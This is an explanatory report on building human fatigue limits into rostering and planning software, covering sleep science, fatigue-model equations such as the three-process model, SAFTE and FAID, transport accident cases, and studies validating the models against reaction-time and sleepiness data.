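# Encoding human fatigue limits as hard constraints in AI planning systems

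## Fatigue, planning software and hard limits

In transport and medicine, fatigue means a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, a long time awake, the time of day or workload. Airlines, railways, haulage firms and hospitals run through the night, and many of them use software to assign duties. Programmers can build fatigue limits into that software. Some limits are legal caps on hours, and others rely on a fatigue model (often called a biomathematical model), a set of equations that predicts alertness or performance from work and sleep times. Either kind can be a hard constraint, a condition that every accepted plan must meet, however good the plan is otherwise. The software then never offers a plan that breaks the limit, so dispatchers do not have to spot the violation.

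### Where fatigue comes from

The need for sleep grows with every hour awake, and a short night only partly meets it. In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) measured how the effects accumulate in 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for 14 nights, by random assignment, and others went three nights without sleep. In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, performance kept falling on every task, and the deficits eventually matched those from up to two nights without sleep. Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone awake 18 hours a day exceeds that figure by just over two hours daily, or about 30 hours in two weeks. A roster can therefore allow a tolerable amount of sleep every night and still let a crew's fatigue build up.

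A single long day also impairs performance. In a study from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on most tests as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. They reached 17 to 19 hours awake between about 10.30 p.m. and just after midnight, so the result doesn't separate the effect of time awake from that of time of night.

The body clock lowers alertness before dawn, most of all between about 2 and 6 a.m., even in people who are not short of sleep. Scott-Marshall (2024), in *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, reviewed 52 studies of long hours, including one of transport work in which accident risk peaked at 3 a.m. Risk also rises over consecutive shifts, and faster at night. In pooled data, risk was 36% higher on the fourth consecutive night shift than on the first, and 17% higher on the fourth consecutive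 day shift than on the first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had aircrew rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale at the start of the last descent of a duty. The probability of a rating of 7 or worse was 0.16 for daytime duties, 0.32 for night duties and 0.42 for night duties longer than 10 hours.

Waking up brings a shorter impairment called sleep inertia, which leaves people groggy, slow to react and prone to bad decisions. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* reports that estimates of its duration from different studies range from a few minutes to two hours. It is worse after lost sleep, on waking from deep sleep, and on waking between about 3 and 5 a.m. Sleep inertia complicates the use of naps to relieve fatigue. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* cites aviation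 incidents and accidents in which pilots made poor decisions just after a planned rest in flight.

Tired people may not recognise how impaired they are. In the Van Dongen experiment, sleepiness ratings jumped at first and then hardly changed while performance kept falling, and they did not clearly separate the 4-hour group from the 6-hour group. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, kept 91 people awake for a night, let another 91 sleep, and asked all of them after each of five tests how well they had done. The sleep-deprived group did rate themselves lower, with 51% of their ratings at or above the median, against 68% in the rested group. But they correctly judged which side of the median they were on 55% of the time, against 59% for the rested group and 50% for guessing. So the problem is more that people judge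 their own performance poorly even when rested than that sleep loss takes this ability away. The tests were short and unfamiliar, however, and the same paper notes that sleepy drivers who feel impaired generally are. Maki, Fink and Weaver (2022), in *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, warn that people's descriptions of their own fatigue may not track their reaction times. A safety system that waits for workers to object therefore relies on weak evidence, which is the basic case for a limit set from outside.

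### What a planning system does

The classic planning system is an optimizer, a program that searches many possible schedules for the best one by a stated measure. A programmer gives it a variable for each choice (such as whether a nurse works Tuesday night), the conditions a roster must satisfy, and the measure to minimise. With 25 nurses, seven days and four possible assignments per nurse per day, there are 4^175 rosters, or about 10^105. That is too many to check one by one, so solvers rule out large groups of rosters at once. On smaller problems, they can prove that no better roster exists.

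The crudest way to use a language model for scheduling is to describe the problem in words and have the model write the schedule. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested this on 1,132 problems with thirteen models available in spring 2026, without tools, and checked each answer by program. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied every hard constraint in 55.9% of cases, and the next best did so in 29.5%. The models averaged 97% on the easiest set of 28-day nurse rosters and 1.7% on the hardest. For five of the models, reordering the same constraints changed the violation rate by more than chance would explain. Stronger models have come out since, and in practice most people would let the model use a solver.

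Other designs use conventional software to enforce the constraints. The staffing agent in *StaffPro* (2025) proposes schedules to workers and takes in their replies, while a separate algorithm makes sure that the constraints hold, because prompting alone "would hardly produce good results". In *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025), the language model extracts numbers from a written description, and templates turn them into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver then enforces whatever the model extracted, so if the model misreads a 10-hour rest period as 8 hours, the solver enforces 8.

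An agent can also write the solver itself. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) applied the coding agent Claude Code to job-shop problems, in which many jobs compete for the same machines. On one family of ten very large problems, its program's results were 0.0 to 1.8% above the theoretical minimum, against 2.6 to 5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4 to 4.4% for Hexaly, two commercial solvers given the same time on the same workstation. Powerful search is becoming easier to obtain. But job-shop constraints are exact. A machine handles one operation at a time, and an independent program can confirm that it did. No comparable check exists for whether a pilot will be alert enough at 4 a.m.

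### Hard and soft constraints

An optimizer rejects any plan that breaks a hard constraint. It allows a plan to break a soft constraint, but adds a penalty to the total it is trying to minimize. Nurse-rostering problems usually treat the minimum number of staff on a ward as a hard constraint and a nurse's request for Saturday off as a soft one, with a weight that reflects the request's importance.

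An optimizer will break a soft fatigue limit whenever doing so saves more than the penalty. If the penalty is $1,000 for each duty that leaves someone too tired, the optimizer will schedule such a duty to save $3,000 in overtime. Under a hard limit, it could not schedule that duty however much it saved. But hard limits can make rosters more expensive or, when staff are short, leave no feasible roster.

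A constraint is hard only if a solver or a separate checking program rejects every plan that violates it. A language model may fail to follow a "must" in its prompt, as the SCHEDBench figures show, so a prompt alone does not make a constraint hard.

### What the limit can refer to

The simplest constraint to encode is an hours rule, a fixed legal limit on work or rest such as a maximum duty length or a minimum break. Software can check compliance from the timetable alone, and an inspector can verify it with a calendar, but the rule doesn't account for whether people slept.

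A planner can instead set a fatigue threshold, a score from a fatigue model beyond which a schedule counts as unsafe. Scales differ between models. Fatigue Audit InterDyne (FAID), an Australian model that scores schedules from hours of work, gives higher scores to more tiring schedules. A score of 40 matches an ordinary nine-to-five week, and 80 to 100 matches the fatigue of 23 to 24 hours without sleep. In SAFTE, a model that originated in work for the US military, and FAST, the scheduling software built on it, lower scores mean more fatigue. Scott-Marshall's review describes a study that applied FAID to pediatric nurses on 12-hour shifts. The scores ranged from 7 to 154, and 23% of the shifts scored 80 or more, although a cap on shift length would treat all the shifts alike.

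The remaining option is to measure the person, with a reaction-time test, a wrist monitor that records sleep, or a sensor that picks up brain activity. This comes closest to measuring fatigue itself, but a planner has to draw up next month's roster before next month's readings exist. The readings can be used to take someone off today's duty, but they can do little to shape the roster. Same-day readings may also mislead. In *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*, a study of electrode strips worn around the ear, participants who had slept about five hours reacted more slowly in the afternoon but showed no significant change in the morning, so a test at the start of a morning duty would have cleared them.

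### Legal at 4 a.m., illegal before noon

Under the US rule, as Transport Topics' *NTSB Report* stated it in 2014, a truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty and may not drive beyond the 14th hour after coming on duty.

Driver A has had two days off. He gets up at 7 a.m. as usual, reports at 4 p.m., and drives through the night with an hour's break, arriving at 4 a.m. His schedule is legal because he has driven 11 hours and is 12 hours into his 14-hour duty window. But he has been awake for 21 hours and is finishing at the low point of his body clock. Driver B comes off a full day's duty at 9.45 p.m., sleeps from 10.30 to 6.30, and sets out at 7.30 on a four-hour run in daylight. She has had 9 hours and 45 minutes off duty, 15 minutes less than the required 10 hours, so the rule forbids the whole trip. An optimizer with these rules as hard constraints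 accepts A's schedule and rejects B's.

A fatigue threshold would probably sort those two correctly, but it would not settle every case. In June 2014, a truck driver ran into slowing traffic near Cranbury, New Jersey, and one person died. He was within the hours rule, with 9 hours 37 minutes of driving and 13 hours 32 minutes on duty. According to ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, he had also driven 800 miles overnight from his home to his workplace before the shift and had been awake for 28 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named his fatigue from not sleeping before duty, along with his speed, as the probable cause, and its chairman remarked that hours rules "cannot address what drivers do on their own time". A score computed from duty times cannot address that either. The driver had come on duty in the late morning, and a model without sleep records would have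 assumed he had slept normally. That would be a false negative, a duty that the model passes although the person is dangerously tired.

Responsibility for fatigue can be hard to divide. UPS Flight 1354, a cargo plane, crashed on approach to Birmingham, Alabama, at 4.47 a.m. on August 14, 2013, killing both pilots. The official findings, quoted in AIN's *Too Tired to Fly* (2014), list fatigue in both pilots among the contributing factors. According to Claims Journal's *Pilots’ Fatigue Cited in Probe of Fatal UPS Plane Crash* (2014), investigators attributed the first officer's lack of sleep to how she had used her time off, and said the case raised no questions about US rules or the company's policies. They also thought the early hour had probably made both pilots less alert, including the captain, who had had enough time to sleep. UPS argued that the crew's schedule would have met even the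 stricter rules for passenger pilots. The NTSB replied that this analysis left out earlier multiday trips, as Claims Journal (2014) reported before the findings came out.

European evidence on hours rules is mixed. After the first phase of its aircrew study, EASA concluded that prescriptive limits alone are not sufficient to prevent high fatigue on night flights. ASDNews' *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members* (2025), a notice of the second phase, said the results had validated the current regulatory approach. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the European approach never relied on limits alone. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* lists legal limits, operator processes and individual responsibility together.

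### Advising a person, binding a machine

Engineers build other limits of the body into machines and schedules. Heat guidelines combine temperature, humidity, sun and wind into one index and shorten work periods as it rises. The lifting equation of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health starts from 23 kg and reduces the recommended load for reach, twisting and repetition. For robots that work beside people, an international specification limits the force and pressure on each part of the body in a collision. Fatigue is the main case because researchers have tested fatigue models against accident records and companies have presented them to regulators.

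A human planner who gets a bad fatigue score can doubt it, call the crew, or remember that the model always overestimates fatigue from early starts. An optimizer applies the threshold to every plan it tries. It also keeps the cheapest plans that pass, which tend to lie close to the limit. Schedules near the threshold whose fatigue the model underestimates will therefore turn up in the final roster more often than if a person had drawn it up without trying to optimize the score. Errors in the other direction rule out safe work and may leave night shifts uncovered. A model can be accurate enough to advise a human planner and still not be accurate enough to serve as a hard constraint, which raises the question of how accurate it must be for that use.

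## Calculating fatigue from a work schedule

A fatigue model converts duty times into a score. It first estimates when the person will sleep. It then tracks how the need for sleep builds up and wears off, adds the effect of the body clock, and converts the total to a scale that a planner can read. A mistake in the sleep estimate affects every later step.

Most of these models descend from the two-process model of sleep regulation, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. Process S is sleep pressure, which rises towards a ceiling while a person is awake and falls much faster during sleep. Process C is the body clock, a daily rhythm that continues whether the person sleeps or not. Researchers derived the shape of process S from slow waves in recordings of the sleeping brain, according to *The two-process model of sleep regulation revisited* (2004). *Optimization of light exposure and sleep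 schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* uses time constants of 18.2 hours awake and 4.2 hours asleep, from a study of eight healthy people. A time constant is the time a curve takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its limit. This difference in speed is roughly why eight hours of sleep can make up for sixteen awake.

### Estimating when people sleep

A planner knows when a crew will work but not when it will sleep, so the software has to estimate the crew's sleep from the duty times. *Biomathematical Fatigue Modelling in Civil Aviation Fatigue Risk Management* (2010), a guide from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, notes that these estimates are less accurate than readings from a wrist recorder.

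In FAST, SAFTE's scheduling software, a component called AutoSleep estimates sleep from the work schedule. It first blocks out the hours when sleep is impossible or unlikely: duty, the commute, and the time between the call to work and the start of duty. *Validation of FAST Model Sleep Estimates with Actigraph Measured Sleep* (Gertler, Hursh and colleagues, 2012) reports that US locomotive engineers commuted 48 minutes on average from home and got their call an hour and three quarters before duty. Ten hours off would leave such an engineer at most about seven and a half hours for sleep.

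AutoSleep then fills the remaining time using settings for normal bedtime, maximum sleep on workdays and on rest days, and an afternoon "forbidden zone" when it assumes nobody sleeps. Gertler and colleagues moved the bedtime later and shortened the forbidden zone, and the estimates then matched wrist recorders in 87% of all minutes. Another study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, *Measurement and Estimation of Sleep in Railroad Worker Employees* (2011), looked for the best settings for people who regularly work nights.

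| AutoSleep setting | Original | Revised | Regular night workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal bedtime | 22:00 | 23:00 | 23:00 |
| Most sleep on a workday | 8 h | 8 h | 7 h |
| Most sleep on a rest day | 8 h | 8.5 h | 9 h |
| Forbidden zone | 12:00–20:00 | 13:00–19:00 | 16:00–19:00 |

These settings describe how an average person uses the time available. To score the work histories of train crews in *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*, Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006) had to assume that everyone slept as much as the schedule, calls, commute and personal obligations allowed, up to eight hours a day.

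The three-process model, which extends Borbély's model, simulates sleep instead. *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* (Ingre, Van Leeuwen et al., 2014) tests a version in which a person falls asleep when predicted alertness drops below one threshold and wakes when it rises above a higher one. This version allows no sleep within an hour of duty. *Predictions from the Three-Process Model of Alertness* (Åkerstedt, Folkard and Portin, 2004) includes some habits, such as a normal bedtime of 23:00 and a bedtime one hour after a night shift ends. The model predicts short daytime sleep because the body clock raises alertness during the day. People do sleep badly then, and those who go to bed between morning and noon sleep about four and a half hours.

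### The equations

The three-process model works in units of alertness, so its process S runs the other way from Borbély's: it falls during waking and recovers during sleep. Åkerstedt and colleagues set out the equations, and Ingre and colleagues list the constants used here. While a person is awake,

S = 2.4 + (S₀ − 2.4) × e^(−0.0353t)

where t is the number of hours since waking, S₀ is the level of S at waking (14 after a full night's sleep), 2.4 is the floor that S approaches, and 0.0353 is the hourly rate of decline. During sleep, S climbs towards a ceiling of 14.3:

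S = 14.3 − (14.3 − S₁) × e^(−0.381t)

Here S₁ is the value of S when the person fell asleep and t is the number of hours asleep. This curve is steepest when S is lowest, so on its own it would predict that anyone could make up a very large sleep loss in a single night. The developers later added a "brake" that makes S rise in a straight line below 12.2, by 0.8 an hour, which is the curve's slope at 12.2. Above that level S follows the curve, with S₁ set to 12.2 and t counted from when S reaches 12.2.

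The body clock is a wave with a 24-hour period:

C = 2.5 × cos(2π(T − 16.8)/24)

T is the time of day in hours, 2.5 is the height of the wave, and 16.8 puts its peak at 16:48 and its low point at 04:48. A smaller 12-hour wave, process U, represents the afternoon slump:

U = −0.5 + 0.5 × cos(2π(T − 19.8)/12)

U takes away at most one point of alertness, at 13:48 and again at 01:48. The third process in the model's name is sleep inertia, or process W:

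W = −5.72 × e^(−1.51t)

with t again in hours since waking. It takes 5.7 points off alertness at the moment of waking, 1.3 after an hour and 0.3 after two.

The alertness score is the sum of these terms. It can run from 1 to 21, but in practice 14 means high alertness and 3 extreme sleepiness. The slow eye movements of drowsiness begin at a score of about 7. A linear formula, originally KSS = 10.6 − 0.6 × (S + C + U + W), converts the score to the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). A KSS of 7 means sleepy but without effort to stay awake.

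Ingre and colleagues checked each term against the ratings of 136 aircrew, who logged their sleep and sleepiness on phones and tablets. With the body clock at its default setting, S with the brake, C and U together gave the best fit. Adding W made the fit worse, probably because few people in the sample had to wake abruptly after too little sleep. The best conversion for the three remaining terms was

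KSS = 9.68 − 0.46 × (S + C + U)

The two formulas differ more by day than at night. A nighttime alertness score of 4.8 gives a KSS of 7.7 by the original formula and 7.5 by the refitted one, while a daytime score of 12.6 gives 3.0 and 3.9, respectively.

Adding the terms together is a simplification. Sleep pressure and the body clock appeared to interact when researchers applied the two-process model to people living on days much longer or shorter than 24 hours. *Investigating the interaction between the homeostatic and circadian processes of sleep-wake regulation* (2003) notes that the scales used to measure alertness could also have produced this apparent interaction.

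### A night shift worked through

A worker sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00, stays up all day, and works from 22:00 to 06:00. At 04:00 she has been awake for 21 hours, so S = 2.4 + 11.6 × e^(−0.0353 × 21) = 7.9. Her body clock is near its lowest point, so C = −2.4, and U = −0.7. The three add up to an alertness score of 4.8, which gives a KSS of 9.68 − 0.46 × 4.8 = 7.5.

In the second version of her day, she also sleeps from 14:00 to 16:00. S is 11.5 when she falls asleep. It rises in a straight line to 12.2 in the first 55 minutes, then along the curve to 12.9, and declines again from 16:00. The table leaves out W, which would have faded completely by the start of the shift. The sums may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

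| Time | S | C | U | Alertness, no nap | KSS, no nap | S, nap | Alertness, nap | KSS, nap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 13.6 | −1.7 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| 10:00 | 12.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| 12:00 | 12.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 12.1 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| 14:00 | 11.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| 16:00 | 10.8 | 2.4 | −0.7 | 12.6 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
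| 18:00 | 10.3 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| 20:00 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| 22:00 (shift starts) | 9.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| 00:00 | 8.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 02:00 | 8.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 04:00 | 7.9 | −2.4 | −0.7 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 06:00 (shift ends) | 7.6 | −2.4 | −0.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

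Her alertness hardly changes between 08:00 and 18:00, because the rising effect of her body clock offsets her growing need for sleep. After about 20:00, both lower it. Without the nap, her score drops below 7 at about 00:12 and stays there for the last 5 hours 48 minutes of the shift. With the nap, it drops below 7 shortly before 02:00 and stays there for about four hours. Åkerstedt and colleagues treat the share of working time spent below 7 as one of the main measures of a schedule's risk. They also warn that at scores between 5 and 3, sleep-like brain activity may intrude even when a person is active. Her score is in that range from before 04:00 to the end of the shift without the nap, but never falls that low with it.

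But a planning system that estimated her sleep would not include the nap. AutoSleep's revised settings forbid sleep between 13:00 and 19:00. The settings for regular night workers would permit a nap at 14:00, but she has already slept more than the seven hours they allow on a workday. In the three-process model, alertness has to fall below 8.38 before sleep begins, and hers is 12.3 at 14:00. The roster would therefore get the scores calculated without the nap. A planner who wanted to count the nap would have to enter it by hand and have reason to believe she would take it.

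The scores also depend on the constants. Ingre and colleagues found that their aircrew's body clocks peaked at about 15:00, nearly two hours earlier than the default. With that peak, no U, and a conversion refitted to match (KSS = 9.30 − 0.41 × (S + C)), the worker who skips the nap scores 7.0 at 04:00 instead of 7.5. Changing the constants shifts the score about three quarters as much as the nap does. A threshold set for one version of a model should be checked before it is used with another.

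### The second night

Suppose the worker, who took no nap, does the same shift the next night. Under the three-process rules, she goes to bed at 07:00 with S at 7.4. S recovers by 0.8 an hour while the body clock rises, and she wakes at about noon, after five hours of sleep, when the total passes the waking threshold of 11.38. For the same morning, AutoSleep's revised settings would predict sleep until the forbidden zone begins at 13:00, and its settings for regular night workers would predict the full seven hours, until 14:00.

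For these sleeps, the three-process equations give a KSS at 04:00 on the second night of 7.7 after five hours, 7.4 after six and 7.1 after seven. The choice of sleep rule therefore changes the score by up to 0.6, as much as the nap did on the first night, although the duty times are identical. The nap would not have helped on the second night, because it would have left her less sleepy at 07:00, she would have woken at about 11:00, and her KSS at 04:00 would again have been 7.7.

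Both kinds of rule can misestimate sleep, so their estimates need checking. AutoSleep tends to assume a full night's sleep whenever one will fit, but railroad workers' logbooks show that they often do not take it. The three-process rules can underestimate sleep. When Åkerstedt and colleagues applied them to four pilots on an ultra-long-range flight, the estimated sleep was shorter than the pilots had reported, and all four spent more time at risk in the simulation.

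### SAFTE, FAID and the other models

*Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting* (Hursh, Redmond and colleagues, 2004) describes how SAFTE represents the capacity for mental work as a reservoir of 2,880 units. Each minute awake drains half a unit, so four days without sleep would empty a full reservoir. Sleep refills it at up to 4.4 units a minute, faster when the reservoir is low and when the body clock favours sleep. The first five minutes after each awakening add nothing, so broken sleep restores less than the same amount of unbroken sleep.

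The output is an effectiveness score from 0 to 100. It reflects how full the reservoir is, adjusted for the body clock and reduced by up to five points in the first two hours after waking. SAFTE's body clock combines a 24-hour and a 12-hour wave, and performance is highest at about 20:00 and lowest at about 04:00. If the worker in the example wakes with a full reservoir, she has used 630 units by 04:00 and has 78% left. The 2006 railroad report equates a score of 70 with being awake for 21 hours after an eight-hour sleep, as she is at 04:00, so the body clock would account for the eight-point difference.

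The rate at which the reservoir drains is uncertain. The figure of half a unit a minute, about 1% an hour, comes from people doing arithmetic during 72 hours without sleep. When the army restricted 66 people to between three and nine hours a night and tested their reaction times, the loss was about 0.5% an hour. Recovery was also much slower, with a time constant of about 1,300 minutes instead of 375. Hursh and his co-authors could not say whether the difference in tasks explained the gap.

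After a week of short nights, people had not returned to their normal performance after three full nights of sleep, so SAFTE's developers added a process that adjusts the reservoir's capacity during long periods of restricted sleep. The three-process model uses its brake to account for restricted sleep. In a simulated week of six-hour nights, its sleepiness score stopped rising on about the fourth day. Volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness also levelled off in the Van Dongen experiment, but their performance kept getting worse. A schedule could therefore stay within a limit on predicted sleepiness through a run of short nights while the crew's reactions were still slowing.

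FAID requires only hours of work as input. Each work period adds fatigue and each break removes some, by amounts that depend on its length, its time of day and how recently it occurred within the past seven days. FAID estimates sleep as an output, using databases of how long people slept in breaks of various kinds, and users cannot enter their own figure. It would therefore give the worker the same score with or without the nap. An advantage of this simplicity is that a company already has all the data the model needs, and nobody has to defend a sleep estimate for a particular person.

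The best side-by-side description of these models is now more than twenty years old. Before a workshop in Seattle in June 2002, Mallis, Mejdal and colleagues (2004), in *Summary of the Key Features of Seven Biomathematical Models of Human Fatigue*, asked the developers of seven models to fill in a questionnaire, so the answers are the developers' own claims. All seven models estimated how much sleep restores, and six estimated the effect of time awake, FAID being the exception. They differed most in what they required from the user:

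| Model | Required input | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Two-process model | Sleep and wake times | Parent of the others, built for sleep research |
| Three-process model (as the Sleep/Wake Predictor) | Work hours | Simulates sleep if none is entered |
| SAFTE | Sleep and wake times, which FAST can estimate | Sleep reservoir |
| FAID | Work hours | No sleep input at all |
| System for Aircrew Fatigue Evaluation (SAFE) | Work hours, number of pilots, number of flights, extra crew, bunks | Built for UK aviation, adjusted with data from long-haul flights |
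| Circadian Alertness Simulator (CAS) | Work hours | Different rates for different kinds of activity |
| Interactive Neurobehavioral Model | Sleep and wake times, light levels | Light shifts the body clock |

Later models have added inputs. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* (Flynn-Evans, Kirkley and colleagues, 2020) used four models in a simulated space mission. One of them, the Unified Model of Performance, accepts the dose and timing of caffeine, and another takes light levels. All four needed a sleep schedule, which mission control had fixed in advance, something few employers can do.

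### What the models leave out

What a missing factor does to a planned roster depends partly on whether anyone could know it beforehand.

| Factor | Treatment in the models | Known when the roster is drawn up? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual sleep need, morning or evening type | Optional in the three-process model | Yes, if workers are asked |
| Workload | SAFE counts flights and crew; SAFTE leaves it out | Partly |
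| Time on task | SAFE, FAID and CAS include it | Yes |
| Commuting | FAST subtracts typical travel times from sleep | Typical times only |
| Illness and sleep disorders | Mostly left out; the three-process software accepts a note of sleep problems | Rarely |
| Caffeine | The Unified Model includes it | No |

Leaving out the factors in the last two rows causes opposite errors. Without caffeine, the calculation makes people look more tired than they are, which costs money but does no harm. Without illness, a sick child or a long drive before work, it makes them look less tired than they are, which produces false negatives. No planner can foresee these events for a particular night next month, so a limit in the planning system has to leave a margin for them, and someone has to be able to take a worker off duty on the day.

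Individual differences are easier to allow for. The scores in the worked example describe an average person. Ingre and colleagues estimated how much people differ in their general level of sleepiness, and found that a quarter of people are at least 0.57 above the average on the KSS and a tenth are at least 1.07 above it. At 04:00 the worker who napped scores 6.9, which is within a limit of 7. By the same estimates, about 43% of people on that schedule would be above 7, and one in ten would be at 7.9 or more. To keep nine people in ten under 7, the limit on the average score would have to be about 5.9, which she exceeds soon after midnight even with the nap. The model doesn't determine what share of staff a threshold should protect, so a company that writes one into an optimizer has to decide.

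Workload is harder, because a roster shows how many flights a crew will make but not how demanding they will be. ITSR's *Use of bio mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010), a safety alert from an Australian rail regulator, lists monotony, noise, vibration and heat among the factors to consider alongside a model's score. A check that covers only duty hours also leaves out the commute home. If the worker who took no nap drives home at 06:30, her KSS is still 7.3.

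The three-process model and SAFTE both leave out time on task, which is the most avoidable omission because a planner knows the length of every shift. Åkerstedt and colleagues called this one of the most urgent gaps in their model and explained that no study had measured the effect of a duty's length while controlling for time of day, earlier sleep and time awake. The three-process equations give the worker the same score at 21:00 whether she has been at work since 08:00 or has spent the day at home. A 13-hour shift ending then would finish at a KSS of 4.8, lower than her score at any two-hour mark of the night shift without the nap. An optimizer constrained only by this score could fill the daytime with 13-hour shifts, so a planner who uses such a model still needs a separate cap on hours.

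## Testing a fatigue model against sleep, alertness and reaction time

Researchers test a fatigue model by comparing its scores with measurements from real people, such as reaction time, self-rated sleepiness, or reports of being unfit to work. Adão Martins, Annaheim and colleagues (2021) reviewed 60 studies of wearable fatigue monitors in *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* and noted that fatigue has no gold-standard measure. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on another with the same crews.

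### What the yardsticks measure and miss

In the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a person responds as fast as possible to a signal that appears at irregular intervals. The standard test lasts 10 minutes, and field studies often use a 5-minute version. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. Researchers also report mean reaction time, response speed (the inverse of reaction time), and the fastest and slowest tenth of responses, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In a 45-day simulated space mission run by Flynn-Evans and colleagues, mean reaction time, response speed and the fastest tenth all got significantly worse, but lapses and the slowest tenth did not. The PVT is very sensitive to lost sleep, but a poor result may not predict poor performance on more complex work, and the test takes people away from their jobs for several minutes.

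People can rate their own fatigue in seconds. Besides the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), many aviation studies use the Samn-Perelli scale, which was developed for pilots and runs from 1 to 7, where 7 means completely exhausted. But people lose track of a slow decline, as the Van Dongen experiment showed. In the simulated mission, Samn-Perelli ratings showed no significant trend over the 45 days, although reactions slowed. The crews did rate themselves more tired after 5-hour nights than after 8-hour nights, so their ratings reflected the previous night but not the longer decline.

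A model that predicts ratings well may therefore predict reaction times badly. *Fatigue risk management based on self reported fatigue* describes a model built to predict PVT results. Its developers had to re-estimate four parameters before it could also predict KSS ratings, partly because the two scales differ and partly because sleepiness follows its own course over time. Model comparisons have used both measures for more than twenty years. Van Dongen (2004) compared several models' predictions with KSS ratings and PVT lapses from laboratory experiments.

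A wrist-worn recorder, or actigraph, measures movement, from which software infers sleep. The best check is to record brain activity with electrodes at the same time. *A narrative review on in-flight use of consumer sleep technologies* lists one such comparison, covering 25 sleep periods in flight. The recorder gave an average of 175 minutes and the electrodes 168. Errors for individual sleep periods could be much larger than this seven-minute difference and still cancel out in the average. Recorders avoid the overreporting that can occur in sleep diaries. In a study that Maki and colleagues reviewed, short-haul pilots wrote down more sleep than their recorders showed. But a recorder estimates only sleep, and a fatigue model must still predict alertness from it.

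### Predicting the average

Roma, Hursh and colleagues (2012), in *Flight Attendant Work/Rest Patterns, Alertness, and Performance Assessment*, tested SAFTE on 178 US flight attendants, each for three to four weeks. The attendants wore wrist recorders and took a 5-minute PVT on a handheld device before and after sleep and work, producing 10,659 usable tests. The researchers entered the recorded sleep into FAST and expressed each PVT result as a percentage of that person's typical best speed. They sorted the tests into nine bands by predicted score and averaged the results in each band. Across the bands, the predicted score accounted for 88% of the variation in average relative speed, 75% in reaction time and 49% in lapses.

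However, the two scales did not match. Predicted scores ranged from well below 65 to above 100, while the averages of actual performance stayed between 75 and 90. The 88% measures how closely the averages follow a straight line, whatever its slope, so it doesn't show that a score of 65 means 65% of normal performance. The averages also varied most at predicted scores of 75 and below. Roma and colleagues suggest that some people resist sleep loss better than others, and that very tired attendants may have used caffeine or other remedies, which the study did not track. SAFTE's usual limit for critical phases of a flight is 77, so the test was least informative near that limit.

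The simulated space mission was a harder test because the sleep loss lasted for weeks. Twenty volunteers, selected to resemble astronauts, lived in crews of four with 5 hours in bed on weeknights and 8 hours at weekends. They took five PVTs a day on 15 days spread over the mission. A hurricane cut one of the five missions short at 20 days. Flynn-Evans and colleagues compared the lapses with the predictions of SAFTE, the Unified Model of Performance and two research models. On most days, the crews' average fell within the margin of error of most of the predictions, and none of the four models was clearly best.

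Before making that comparison, they rescaled each model's output to fit the crews' results as closely as possible. This was reasonable because three of the models predict lapses on a 10-minute test, SAFTE gives a score, and the crews took a 5-minute test. But rescaling removes any constant error, so the study could show that the predictions rose and fell at the right times, but not that a particular score corresponds to a particular level of impairment, which a threshold depends on.

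Field tests on pilots found similar agreement for groups. In *Validation of Fatigue Modeling Predictions in Aviation Operations*, Gregory, Martinez and Flynn-Evans (2017) ran the sleep diaries of 44 short-haul pilots through SAFTE and reported that group results matched the predictions for most of the schedule. Maki and colleagues describe a test of SAFE, the UK aviation model, on 324 pilots from 11 studies. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the pilots' ratings and 0.57 with their reaction times. SAFE predicted too much fatigue in the morning and too little in the evening.

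Such results support using models to rank schedules. IATA's *Applications of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025), guidance from the airlines' trade association, recommends using models more to compare schedules than to check them against a threshold, because their scientific basis is strongest for trends. A roster that scores worse than another is probably more tiring on average, but the scores don't establish how tired a particular pilot will be on a particular night.

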